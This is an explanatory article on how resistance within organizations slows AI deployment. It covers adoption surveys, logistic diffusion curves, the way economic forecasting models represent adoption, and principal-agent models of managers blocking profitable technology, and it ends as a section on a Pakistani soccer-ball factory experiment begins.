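# Internal Organizational Resistance in Forecasts of AI Deployment Speed

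## Deployment speed and the causes of delay

Internal organizational resistance is delay in adopting a technology, caused from within an organization that would gain from using it. Managers, workers, union contracts and purchasing procedures can all cause it. It matters for forecasts of artificial intelligence because an AI system may be able to do a task years before most organizations use it for that task, and predictions about jobs, prices or output depend on the later date. How much of this delay comes from resistance is hard to establish because several other causes produce delays that look the same from outside.

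### Capability, adoption and deployment

Contract review is one example. At a company with several hundred suppliers, someone in the legal department reads each supplier's contract for terms the company does not normally accept, such as unlimited liability or a renewal that takes effect unless the company objects in time.

Capability is what an AI system can do when it is set up and used properly. In contract review, that means finding unwelcome clauses about as reliably as a lawyer does, given the full text and the company's standard terms. Researchers can measure this on a few hundred old contracts, even if no legal department has changed how it works. Adoption is deciding to use the technology, or using it at all. A company has adopted the system once it buys licences, and many surveys count it as an adopter if one lawyer tried the tool last week. Deployment is use in regular work, and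 its natural measure is the share of contracts that go through the system. A company with a licence for every lawyer may still review 95% of its contracts without it.

Most of the available statistics measure adoption. The closest official figure for contract review comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which analysed a special set of questions that the US Census Bureau put to businesses from late 2025. Workers used AI for some work task in 23% of firms. Document analysis, the category that would include contract review, accounted for 47% of such cases. If that is a share of the firms with AI-using workers, somebody analyses documents with AI in about one US firm in nine. This figure does not measure how many of the documents go through AI. Forecasting models try to capture that with a diffusion share, the fraction of the work AI can affect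 that people actually do with it.

### How far AI use has spread

Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks a rotating panel of about 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. According to the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026, in *AI and Employment*), 3.7% answered yes in September 2023 and about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the question from use "in producing goods or services" to use in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. That jump came mostly from the new wording, so the figures before and after the change don't form a single trend. Bonney and colleagues used the broader question and had about 117,000 responses, at a response rate of around 10%.

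With help from central banks, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (2026) reports that 69% of their firms were using some form of AI. Allen's Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), compares the American results with the Census series and a quarterly survey of workers. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) compares the Census figures with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey and with payment records from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. The consultancy Kent Applied reproduces the Census series, which now runs into November 2026, in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026).

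| Source | Period | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonney and colleagues | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | US firms, each counted once | 18% |
| Bonney and colleagues | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | US firms, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Allen | Nov 2025 | US workers who use generative AI for work at all | 41% |
| Allen | Nov 2025 | US workers who use it for work daily | 12% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nov 2025 | US firms, according to their executives | 78% |
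| Benaich, on McKinsey | May–June 2026 | Respondents in 97 countries whose organization regularly uses AI | nearly 90% |
| Benaich, on Ramp | Sept 2026 | US businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI that month | 55.9% |
| Kent Applied, on the Census series | Two weeks to Oct 4, 2026 | US firms, each counted once | 24.6% |

Part of the spread depends on whether adoption is weighted by firms or by employment. According to Allen's figures, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ only 27% of workers, while firms with 250 or more make up under 1% of firms and employ 56%. Large firms also use AI more. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison charted the Census data by firm size up to early October 2026. Use was 40.7% in the largest class, 28% and 34% in the two classes below it, and between 21% and 24% in every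 class under 50 employees. With these rates, the same survey answers give an adoption rate of about 23% when weighted by firms and about 34% when weighted by employment.

Weighting, however, accounts for only 14 of the 60 points between 18% and the executives' 78%. Yotzov and colleagues describe the 78% as a share of firms, but Allen points out that the American survey weights firms by employment. The fair comparison is therefore with the Census Bureau's employment-weighted figure of 32%. Allen thought that differences in samples and units of analysis were probably the largest source of disagreement. The 32% figure, published a month after Allen's note, makes this harder to believe, at least for the two business surveys.

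The wording of the questions probably explains much of the remaining gap. The Census Bureau asks a yes-or-no question about the last two weeks. The executives ticked the technologies their firm was using from a list (text generation, visual content, data processing with machine learning, image processing, robotics, autonomous vehicles), and one tick was enough to count the firm as a user. When Allen counts only large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, the American figure drops from 78% to 54%. Allen also suggests that Census respondents may take the question to mean substantial use, and that executives may now feel some pressure to report AI as a sign of efficiency. Both explanations seem plausible, but nobody has measured either effect.

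For a forecast, how often people use AI matters at least as much as whether they use it. Although 41% of workers used generative AI, only 12% used it daily. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey averaged 1.5 hours of use a week, under 4% of a forty-hour week, and 28% did not use it. About nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's employment or productivity over three years.

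Survey estimates of adoption also depend on who answers. Workers used AI in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms reported AI in a business function. Bonney and colleagues find that workers sometimes use AI in firms that have not adopted it, and that the reverse also happens. Some of this worker use is unofficial, meaning that employees use tools their employer has not approved. For this reason, *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026), a German survey of nearly 10,000 employees, treats employer-led and employee-initiated use as separate channels. Allen doubts that unofficial use still explains much of the disagreement among American estimates, since executives also report such high rates. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026), a St. Louis Fed article on the Ramp data, notes that payment records leave out free tools and AI features inside other software.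 They can also include subscriptions that staff rarely use.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from a representative sample on how deeply workers use generative AI. In four survey waves from August 2025 to May 2026, Bick and colleagues showed American workers the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which ones they did, and for which of those they regularly used generative AI. For two in five tasks, more than 20% of the workers who did the task used AI for it, but the share did not exceed 70% for any task. Bick and colleagues call this "widespread but shallow". They measure the share of workers who use AI for a task, not the share of the work done with it, so a paralegal who uses a chatbot for one contract a month and one who uses it for every contract may both report regular use.

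### The logistic curve

Forecasters commonly draw the spread of a technology as a logistic curve, an S-shaped path on which use grows slowly, then quickly, then levels off at a ceiling. If S is the share using the technology at time t, then

S(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where K is the ceiling, r sets the speed, and m is the date at which use reaches half the ceiling. The shape follows from one assumption about growth. New users arrive in proportion to the number of existing users, from whom others learn, and also in proportion to the room left below the ceiling, so that S rises at a rate of rS(1 − S/K). A cause of delay can push m later, reduce r or lower K. A forecaster who confuses a late start with a low ceiling will be wrong by more every year.

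Two points from the Census series give a rough illustration. The share of firms using AI was 17.3% in the two weeks to November 16, 2025 and 24.6% in the two weeks to October 4, 2026. If every firm will eventually use AI, so that K is 100%, the logistic curve through those points has an r of about 0.50 a year and reaches half of all firms at the end of 2028. If 40% of firms will never have a use for it, K is 60%, and a curve with an r of about 0.61 fits the same points. That curve reaches half of all firms a year later, and by late 2035 it is at 60%, while the first is at 97%. The early part of a logistic curve generally gives little information about its ceiling, so a forecaster has to estimate the ceiling from other evidence.

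Firms have recently predicted their AI use fairly well six months ahead. According to TechInformed's report on a July 2026 paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, just over 20% of businesses in late 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Businesses were too optimistic in 2023, when they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter but it grew by only 14%.

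A curve that counts firms also misses everything that happens after a firm adopts. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot that OpenAI sells to organizations, to measure output tokens, the units of text the system produces. Total output grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organizations that had already adopted by June 2025 it grew roughly fourfold, so about half of the increase came from existing customers. The Census share of firms rose by about two-fifths over a slightly longer and later period. The two figures describe different populations, and more text is not the same as more work done, but they suggest that deployment inside adopting firms can grow much faster than the number of adopters. Among public companies, the larger ones were more likely to adopt but produced fewer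 output tokens per employee once they had.

### Why organizations wait

A legal department may have several reasons for still reading every contract by hand. The technology may be unreliable. If it misses one unusual clause in twenty, and nobody knows which one, a lawyer has to reread the whole document and the saving disappears. The fixed costs of the licence, the security check and the connection to the company's contract storage are about the same for 50 contracts a year as for 5,000, so a small firm may sensibly never pay them. There is also the reorganization cost, which is the time and money needed to change jobs, data and processes so that the tool becomes useful. Legal duties of confidentiality, or uncertainty over who is liable for the system's mistakes, can also cause delay.

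Reporting from companies supports most of this list. In Peck's November 2026 Axios article, *AI's anti-change agents*, executives say that entire workflows may need a redesign, and one describes inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what it had bought. A consultant tells Peck that companies that fear liability are simply stopping. Bick and colleagues find that clerical and administrative workers use AI less than measures of its capability would predict, and they suggest limited technical skills, compliance rules and data privacy as possible reasons. Their data are also consistent with workers making a one-time effort to learn the tool on an obvious case and then extending it to other tasks.

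Internal resistance is another cause of delay. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told investors in its 2026 filing to go public that "the natural resistance to change within organizations" was an obstacle to its growth. This is weak evidence, because a company that sells AI would rather blame its customers' habits than its product, and the phrase could cover any of the causes above.

### A test for resistance

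A delay counts as internal resistance when a person or procedure inside the organization blocks or slows adoption that would benefit the organization as a whole, after all costs. Adopting now must be better for the organization than both adopting later and never adopting.

In an invented example, the contract tool would save a company $300,000 a year after licence fees and the cost of checking its output, and would cost $500,000 to set up. Over three years, the company would gain $400,000 by starting now. If next year's version will cost only $150,000 to set up, waiting a year would gain it $450,000, from two years of savings minus the set-up cost. The company should then wait, and a lawyer who argues for waiting is giving good advice. If next year's set-up cost will be $400,000 instead, waiting would gain only $200,000, so the company should start now. The delay would be due to resistance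 if the head of the legal department kept finding reasons to put off the trial to avoid losing a third of the staff.

A survey would record that neither company uses AI for contracts, so low use alone cannot show resistance. A stated objection cannot show it either, because a lawyer who warns that the software misses clauses may be protecting the company or protecting a job. The test, for objections and purchasing procedures alike, has to be what the organization would gain. A security review that prevents losses greater than those caused by the delay is a cost of adoption, but a review that takes nine months because the committee meets twice a year counts as resistance even if nobody opposes the purchase.

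The most direct survey evidence on this question comes from comparing people who do similar work. In most of the tasks Bick and colleagues studied, fewer than half of the workers who do the task use AI for it, although much the same technology is on offer to all of them. They also find that workers tend to have a lot of autonomy in the occupations where AI use is higher than capability measures predict. This pattern could arise because permission is part of the problem, or because people who control their own work have more reason to produce more. Bick and colleagues mention both explanations but cannot choose between them.

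Better evidence requires comparing organizations that would gain about the same amount from deploying AI but differ in who can block it. The ideal comparison would be two legal departments with the same contracts, software and prices, only one of which needs consent from the people whose work the software would replace.

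## How forecasting models represent adoption

To predict output or jobs in 2030, forecasters need a figure for how much work people will do with AI by then, and many simply assume one. They draw a logistic curve for the diffusion share, choose its speed, and read off a value for each year. The curve doesn't specify what delays adoption, so it can represent any cause of delay.

Some models contain an explicit friction, a cost or limit that slows change. The pace then depends on the choices people in the model make. For example, if building a data centre quickly costs more than building it slowly, investors will spread the work over several years. In a model with no friction, AI takes over a task as soon as it can do the task more cheaply than a person. A model needs a friction at the point where an organization decides whether to use AI if it is to represent a department head who keeps postponing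 a trial or a union that withholds consent. The models below put their frictions elsewhere or have none.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a September working paper from the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, has the most detailed recent treatment of the diffusion share. It divides the economy's work into tasks, such as reviewing contracts, and each task into instances, such as reviewing one contract.

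Three numbers then describe AI at any date. The affected share, m, is the fraction of the economy's tasks that AI affects, weighted by what employers pay for them. The diffusion share, d, is the fraction of the instances of those tasks that people do with AI. The gain, a, is the fall in the natural log of the cost of each instance done with AI. A gain of 0.45 means that an instance costs about 36% less, or equivalently that productivity on it is about 57% higher.

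Together the three numbers give the gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the labour and capital that go into it. TFP rises when the same workers and equipment produce more. To a first approximation,

TFP gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

where 0.6 is labour's share of income. The formula applies Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting: when the cost of one activity falls, the productivity of the whole economy rises by the size of the fall times that activity's share of spending. In Korinek and colleagues' "substantial change" scenario, about $60 of every $100 of output pays for labour. AI affects 30% of that work, worth $18, and people use it on 40% of the instances, worth $7.20. A saving of 0.45 on $7.20 is about $3.24, so TFP rises by about 3.2%. The exact solution is 2.9%.

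The theorem assumes an efficient economy, in which nobody passes up a profitable use of resources. Internal resistance causes organizations to pass up such uses, so the formula is less accurate when resistance is high, though it is still useful for rough calculations.

| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share of tasks, m | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Diffusion share, d | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
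| Gain per use, a | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of all task instances done with AI, m × d | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| TFP gain, by the approximation | 0.7% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| TFP gain, full simulation | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP compared with a path without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

GDP rises by more than TFP because automated work needs equipment. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 13.8% larger than without AI. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and do not offer them as predictions.

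All three scenarios start from a d of 0.10 in mid-2026. Korinek and colleagues base this on Census Bureau results for late 2025, when 18% of firms used AI, or 32% weighted by employment. They set d lower than these shares because adopters use AI on few tasks and on only some instances of each. That is a sensible judgment, but they don't calculate 0.10 from either share. Using the employment-weighted share, a d of 0.10 would mean that adopting firms do nearly a third of their affected work with AI. This seems high, given that executives average an hour and a half of AI use a week. It is more plausible if the affected tasks are mostly ones where people already use AI a lot, which is likely given how Korinek and colleagues measure m.

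The mid-2026 value of m, 0.14, comes from a measure called observed exposure, which scores each occupation by the share of working time spent on tasks for which people already make significant use of Claude at work. Tasks with little use count as zero, and use that assists a person counts as half. If every legal department refused to use AI on contracts, contract review would therefore drop out of m, even though AI could review contracts as well as before. The 2030 values of m come instead from ratings of which tasks language models could feasibly speed up. A rise in m from 0.14 to 0.3 thus combines better AI with wider use of existing AI, and resistance could slow the wider use.

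Even perfect measurements could not separate m from d in this model, because the two affect the results only through their product. If AI can do 60% of the economy's work and people use it for a fifth of that, the TFP gain is the same as if AI could do 20% of the work and people used it for three-fifths of that.

The 2030 values of d are assumptions that Korinek and colleagues chose after considering the rapid recent uptake of language models and the much slower spread of earlier technologies such as hybrid corn and electric power. In August 2026 they also asked 10,980 American adults what share of the tasks AI can do people will actually use it for at work in 2030. The median answer was 40%, and the middle half ranged from 22% to 61%. The three scenario values almost exactly match the median and quartiles, though Korinek and colleagues do not say that the survey informed them. The match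 shows that the scenarios cover the range of public opinion, but it is weak evidence about what organizations will do.

Between mid-2026 and 2030, d follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, and the two endpoints fix its speed. The growth rate r is about 0.23 a year in the modest scenario, 0.51 in the substantial one and 0.74 in the extreme one. The diffusion share reaches one half around the end of 2035, in late 2030 and in mid-2029 respectively. The substantial scenario has AI spreading across instances of affected work about as fast as it now spreads across firms, since an r of 0.50 fits the recent Census series on firms if every firm eventually adopts. That is not a bold assumption, given how quickly ChatGPT Enterprise customers have been increasing their use after adopting.

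The 100% ceiling has little effect by 2030, but it means that every instance of every affected task eventually goes to AI. The scenarios therefore cannot represent a contract term that permanently reserves some work for people, though a slower curve could represent one that delays the change.

In this model, firms give each instance of a task to whichever is cheaper, a worker or a machine, and d follows a fixed path set outside the model. Managers, unions and purchasing departments make no decisions. In the substantial scenario, firms still do 60% of the affected instances without AI in 2030 because, in the equations, AI has not yet raised productivity on those instances. A contract that a lawyer reads by hand because the head of department blocked the software is therefore identical, in the model, to a contract that the software cannot handle.

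The frictions that Korinek and colleagues model explicitly take effect after AI has taken over the work. Displaced workers search less effectively outside their old occupations, growing occupations post only part of the openings they need each month, and wages adjust slowly. Firms that need fewer workers leave positions empty when people quit and lay off the remaining surplus within the month. A union contract that allowed cuts only through departures would slow this process, but the model doesn't include one.

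These frictions have a large effect on unemployment but a fairly small one on output. When Korinek and colleagues make wages much stickier, the GDP gain in the substantial scenario falls only from 8.3% to 7.7%. Changing the supply of capital has a larger effect, moving the same gain between 6.4% and 10.0%.

Korinek and colleagues do not run the same kind of check on d, the adoption term, which is where an allowance for resistance would go. They change d only together with m and a, so their results do not isolate the effect of slower adoption. From the modest scenario to the extreme one, the product of m, d and a grows twentyfold, with m growing by a factor of 2.5, d by 3, and a by about 2.7. The assumption about adoption therefore contributes slightly more to the spread than either the assumption about what AI can do or the one about how much it helps. Korinek and colleagues say future versions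 might include differences in firms' capacity to adopt.

### Assumed adoption in other forecasts

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a study of what very fast adoption could do to spending and financial markets, uses the same sort of curve for the share of automatable tasks that firms actually automate, but allows the ceiling to be below 100%. The paper attributes the gap between what AI can do and what firms automate to factors including checking the output, liability, integration with existing systems and organizational adaptation. The model combines all of these in a single speed parameter, so a reader who expected courts to settle liability next year could not work out how much faster adoption should be.

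Slow adoption is also beneficial in this model because it gives institutions time to absorb displaced workers before lost wages reduce demand. Whether resistance is harmful or protective depends on which other problems a modeller includes, and in the simpler productivity formula it can only be harmful.

Forecasts from 2023 and 2024 tended to treat adoption more crudely. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth in the ten years after adoption became widespread. The estimate did not specify when that period would begin, so it did not address most of the question of delay. The McKinsey Global Institute gave a range that year and attributed much of its width to how fast companies would adopt the technology.

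The economist Daron Acemoglu was far more cautious. In a 2024 paper, he counted only the exposed tasks that would be profitable to automate within about ten years, a little under a quarter of them. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarizes his result as about 0.07 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year. His restriction excludes tasks for which AI costs more than it saves, but it still counts tasks in organizations that would gain from AI and do not use it. Internal resistance would therefore push even this low estimate lower, at least until those organizations adopted AI.

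Sources give conflicting accounts of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, which a University of Pennsylvania group uses to project the effects of policy and technology. Korinek and colleagues list one of its 2025 projections alongside Goldman Sachs's, near their substantial scenario. Karger and colleagues cite a September 2025 projection that puts the gain in GDP at 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075, which is closer to the modest scenario and arrives five years later. Only Karger and colleagues give explicit figures, so it is safer to treat Penn Wharton's as a low forecast. The growth effect also fades, to less than 0.04 percentage points a year in the long run. A one-time gain that spreads along an S-shaped curve would produce this pattern, because it raises growth only while adoption is under way.

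### Models built on computing power

Other models start from computing power and estimate when it will produce AI that can do most jobs. The research group Epoch AI built one of the most economically complete, *GATE* (2025). It has three parts. The first converts spending on chips, data centres and research into effective compute, or computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The second converts effective compute into the share of labour tasks that AI can automate and the number of "digital workers" available for each task. The third converts automation into output, part of which goes back into AI.

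Delay in GATE comes mainly from investment. Epoch AI imposes adjustment costs on both computing equipment and ordinary capital, which make it expensive to expand capacity quickly. Users can change these costs in the online version. The costs postpone the date at which AI can do a task, but Epoch AI describes no friction that would hold back an organization once there is enough compute to automate its work.

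Users can also choose whether displaced workers move smoothly to tasks that AI cannot yet do or leave the labour force for good. Epoch AI left out the cases between these extremes because the model would then have to place workers according to both their current productivity and when AI is expected to take over their next task. The choice affects how much output the economy loses when AI displaces people, but neither option lets workers influence whether they are displaced.

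GATE cannot represent conflict within an organization because it has only one decision-maker, a benevolent planner who chooses saving and investment to maximize the value of consumption over time for a representative household. Epoch AI adopted the planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets work. An optional setting makes the planner undervalue research by an amount the user picks, because investors do not capture all the benefits of new ideas. A model of internal resistance would need a similar gap between the overall benefits of a decision and the benefits the decision-maker considers. GATE applies the gap to research spending, and a modeller interested in resistance would have to apply it to the use of AI.

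Tom Davidson's 2023 report on how fast AI capabilities might take off also works from compute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites it in support of rapid diffusion, on the grounds that AI that automates part of cognitive work helps to automate the rest, which speeds up later adoption. Davidson's milestones, however, are the dates at which AI could readily automate 20% or 100% of cognitive tasks. "Readily" means roughly that automating would be profitable and that organizations could make the necessary changes to software and workflow within about a year if they tried. This definition allows for some reorganization but not for organizations that do not try, so one that put off the work for five years would not change Davidson's dates.

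The same review describes the opposing view, that regulation, liability, organizational change and infrastructure delay adoption regardless of what AI can do. The two sides disagree about whether sufficiently advanced AI could get around these obstacles.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, mainly forecasts capability, such as when AI will match the best human programmers and AI researchers. In that scenario, the first important user is the AI's developer, which uses it for its own research. A company that builds a system for its own use has already settled most of the questions that delay purchases at other organizations. Capability dates therefore don't show when hospitals or law firms will change how they work. AI could match the best researchers in 2027 and still go unused in 2030 for most of the work it can do.

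### The 2026 expert survey

A survey does not need a model of adoption, because respondents can make their own assumptions about how adoption happens. Karger and colleagues, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average.

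The sample warrants some caution because only 147 of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted, about 3%, finished the survey, and that count includes people later removed for not meeting the criteria. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting the economists by experience and region made little difference to the results, but it cannot correct for whatever makes a person willing to spend a working day on a questionnaire about AI.

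Respondents considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it outperforms freelance programmers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers, and robots can assist in any home or factory. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described capabilities, and that regulation, social norms or integration difficulties could delay their use. A capability counted only if AI could match people on cost and reliability.

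Unreliability and running costs are two common reasons for a legal department to wait, but the rapid scenario removes both for paralegal work. Any delay that economists still expect in that scenario must have other causes, such as set-up and reorganization costs, legal duties or resistance.

The table gives the economists' forecasts. Probabilities are averages and the other figures are medians.

| Scenario | Probability | Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | The same, 2050 |
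|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 8.0% | 25.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 12.9% | 44.7% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 24.2% | 62.0% |
| All things considered | – | 2.5% | 10.1% | 40.0% |

The AI specialists expected somewhat more growth in the rapid scenario, 3.7% a year, and the superforecasters gave the same figure.

The survey's forecasts of work hours are its closest measure of deployment. In a scenario where AI beats paralegals and clerks on quality and price, the median economist expects people to use generative AI in about a quarter of working hours. The share would be higher in office work, because generative AI is of little use in much physical work. But even if all the assisted hours fell in the cognitive occupations, which Korinek and colleagues put at 62% of employment, people in those occupations would use AI in about 39% of their hours and do more than half of their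 work without it.

These figures are close to the 4%, 12% and 30% of task instances done with AI in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios. But five years of growth at 3.3% leave the economy only about 6.5% larger than five years at 2.0%, whereas GDP in the extreme scenario is 32% above its path without AI. The adoption figures are too similar to explain a difference of that size, so most of it must come from what happens when people use AI. In the extreme scenario, AI does outright 90% of the task instances it is used for and more than doubles productivity on each, while an "assisted" hour in the survey could be an hour in which a paralegal asked a chatbot one question. A forecaster could therefore get the adoption rate right and still be far off on GDP.

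Karger and colleagues also split the variation in economists' forecasts of GDP growth to 2030 into its sources. About 84% came from individual economists' own uncertainty, 16% from economists expecting different growth within the same scenario, and only 0.3% from differences in how likely they thought each scenario was. Economists' disagreement about growth is therefore almost entirely about how much the economy will grow at a given level of AI. Respondents may have pictured rather different AI under the same label, which would exaggerate this result, but Karger and colleagues judge the effect to be small.

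Economists with similar expectations about AI differed on the rate of diffusion, the number of new jobs, the lag between adoption and higher productivity, and the response of governments. The breakdown does not separate these sources of disagreement, so it does not show how much is due to slow adoption.

Respondents' written explanations of their forecasts give a better idea of the role of delay. Economists explaining why powerful AI would bring only modest growth most often cited slow and uneven diffusion. "Adoption and reorganization lags" was also among the six most common themes in their explanations of GDP forecasts, along with productivity gains, historical trends, political headwinds, extreme outcomes and demography. Karger and colleagues used a language model to extract the themes, checked them by hand, and had a second model tag each occurrence, so the ranking is probably roughly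 reliable.

None of the six themes refers to managers, unions or purchasing. One economist expected little change by 2030 because of regulation and because "Power plants and robots need to be built first". Another wrote about the new business processes and retraining that firms need before AI shows up in the productivity statistics. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, lists the time businesses need to integrate new tools alongside shortages of energy and chips. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts argued mainly that AI would produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh everything else, not that organizations would adopt it faster.

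The survey had no question asking economists to break diffusion down into causes, so its results don't show that they consider internal resistance unimportant. Many of them reasoned from the decades that passed between the arrival of electricity, cars or personal computers and any visible gain in productivity. Those delays already include any resistance from managers, unions and purchasing departments. A forecaster who takes the delay from electrification and then adds an allowance for resistance may be counting some resistance twice.

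## Why people inside a firm may block a technology that pays

The owner of a firm collects the savings from a new technology but usually needs someone else to introduce it. A manager has to run the trial, retrain the staff and answer for mistakes, and may end up with fewer people, a smaller budget and less standing in the company. Workers may face lower pay or a harder job. Unless managers and workers get some of the gains, they can have good reason to oppose a technology that would benefit the company.

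Workers may also avoid a useful technology because they worry about how using it looks, a reason that is easy to miss because no money changes hands. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers in the United States to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. They could get a longer contract if an evaluator gave good feedback. Workers followed the recommendations less often when the evaluator could see how much they relied on them, and their results got worse. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, estimates that visibility eliminated one in four of the cases in which a worker using the AI would have outperformed the AI alone. Workers feared that relying on AI would signal a lack of confidence in their own judgment. This concern was enough to reduce their use of AI even though none of them had a department to protect.

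### When a manager supports adoption

A manager who looks only to personal interest supports a project if the private gain exceeds the private cost:

p(G + B) > c + (1 − p)F + pR

Here p is the chance that the project succeeds, G is what the manager personally gains from a success, such as credit or more interesting work, and B is any bonus for success. The extra effort is c, the damage from being blamed for a failure is F, and R is what the manager loses by running a smaller department once the technology works. The company's profit enters the condition only through G and B.

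The invented company from earlier would gain $400,000 over three years by starting to use a contract-review tool now. If the project had a one-in-ten chance of failing and losing the company the whole $500,000 set-up cost, the expected gain would fall to $310,000. That is still well above the $140,000 the company could expect from waiting a year.

For the head of the legal department, avoiding the extra work is worth $20,000, and so is credit for a success. A failure would do $50,000 of damage to the head's career, and losing a third of the staff would be as bad as losing another $50,000. With no bonus, the expected gain is 0.9 × $20,000, or $18,000. The expected cost is $20,000 for the extra work, $5,000 for the risk of failure and $45,000 for the smaller department, or $70,000 in all. The head therefore expects to lose $52,000 and opposes the project, even though the company gains $310,000.

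A bonus paid only if the tool works must cover that $52,000 on average. The head expects a 90% chance of collecting it, so the bonus must be slightly more than $57,800. The table shows the same calculation for riskier versions of the project.

| Chance of success | Company's expected gain | Head's expected loss | Bonus needed | Company's expected gain after bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $310,000 | $52,000 | $57,800 | $258,000 |
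| 70% | $130,000 | $56,000 | $80,000 | $74,000 |
| 60% | $40,000 | $58,000 | $96,700 | –$18,000 |

Riskier projects need larger bonuses, because the department head is less likely to collect them. At a 60% chance of success, the company would gain from the tool if the head cooperated without a bonus, but the bonus needed to secure that cooperation would make the project unprofitable. This kind of resistance should therefore stop marginal projects, but only delay very profitable ones or reduce the profit from them. The company could also change the other terms, for example by lowering R with a promise to leave the department's budget alone.

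### Formal and real authority

All this assumes that the chief executive knows what the tool would save, but often only the head of the department knows. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority belongs to whoever has the relevant information. In the paper's model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate, but will rarely want to if the subordinate knows much more and their interests are not too far apart.

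In their model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects that look identical until someone investigates. The superior learns what each is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. An informed superior picks the most profitable project, worth B to the company (in this model B is a profit and not a bonus). If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, since some of the projects would be disastrous and choosing blindly is worse. His favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely their interests agree. Her expected profit, before the cost of investigating, is

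EB + (1 − E)eαB

Suppose a chief executive with many departments has a 10% chance of learning what the legal department's options are worth, and the department's head has an 80% chance. The chief executive actually decides 10% of the time. In 72% of cases (0.9 × 0.8) the head's choice goes through, and in the remaining 18% nobody knows enough to propose anything. With α at 0.3, the company gets about 32% of the profit it could have made (0.1 + 0.72 × 0.3).

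The head can therefore stop the contract tool without refusing it. In the model, the subordinate chooses which projects to report on, so the head can recommend a better filing system, which threatens nobody's job, and leave out the contract tool. The chief executive approves the filing system and never considers the contract tool. A head who dislikes every option can report having found nothing worthwhile, as an uninformed head would.

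Chief executives could investigate more, but in Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding projects. In the model, a company gains by giving superiors more subordinates than they can properly supervise, because an overloaded boss can credibly promise not to interfere. A company may therefore accept some blocked projects in order to hear about others it would otherwise have missed. Urgency also gives the subordinate more influence, since a superior with little time is more likely to approve what he proposes.

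Pay can align a subordinate's advice with the company's interests, but only above a threshold. He recommends the company's best project if he values his reward for it at least as much as his private benefit from his own favourite. A reward just below that level leaves his advice unchanged whenever their interests conflict. In the contract example, a $50,000 bonus would not win the head's support.

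The theory gives no estimate of how often any of this happens. Aghion and Tirole found real authority hard to measure. They point out that counting the times a boss overrules someone is misleading, because subordinates don't propose what they expect to be refused. Resistance is hard to count for the reverse reason, because the missing proposals are ones the boss would have liked.

### The soccer-ball experiment in Pakistan

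The best direct evidence comes from factories in the Pakistani city of Sialkot, which makes about 30 million soccer balls a year. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) gave a clearly profitable technology to randomly chosen firms, then changed the incentives of the workers who had to use it.

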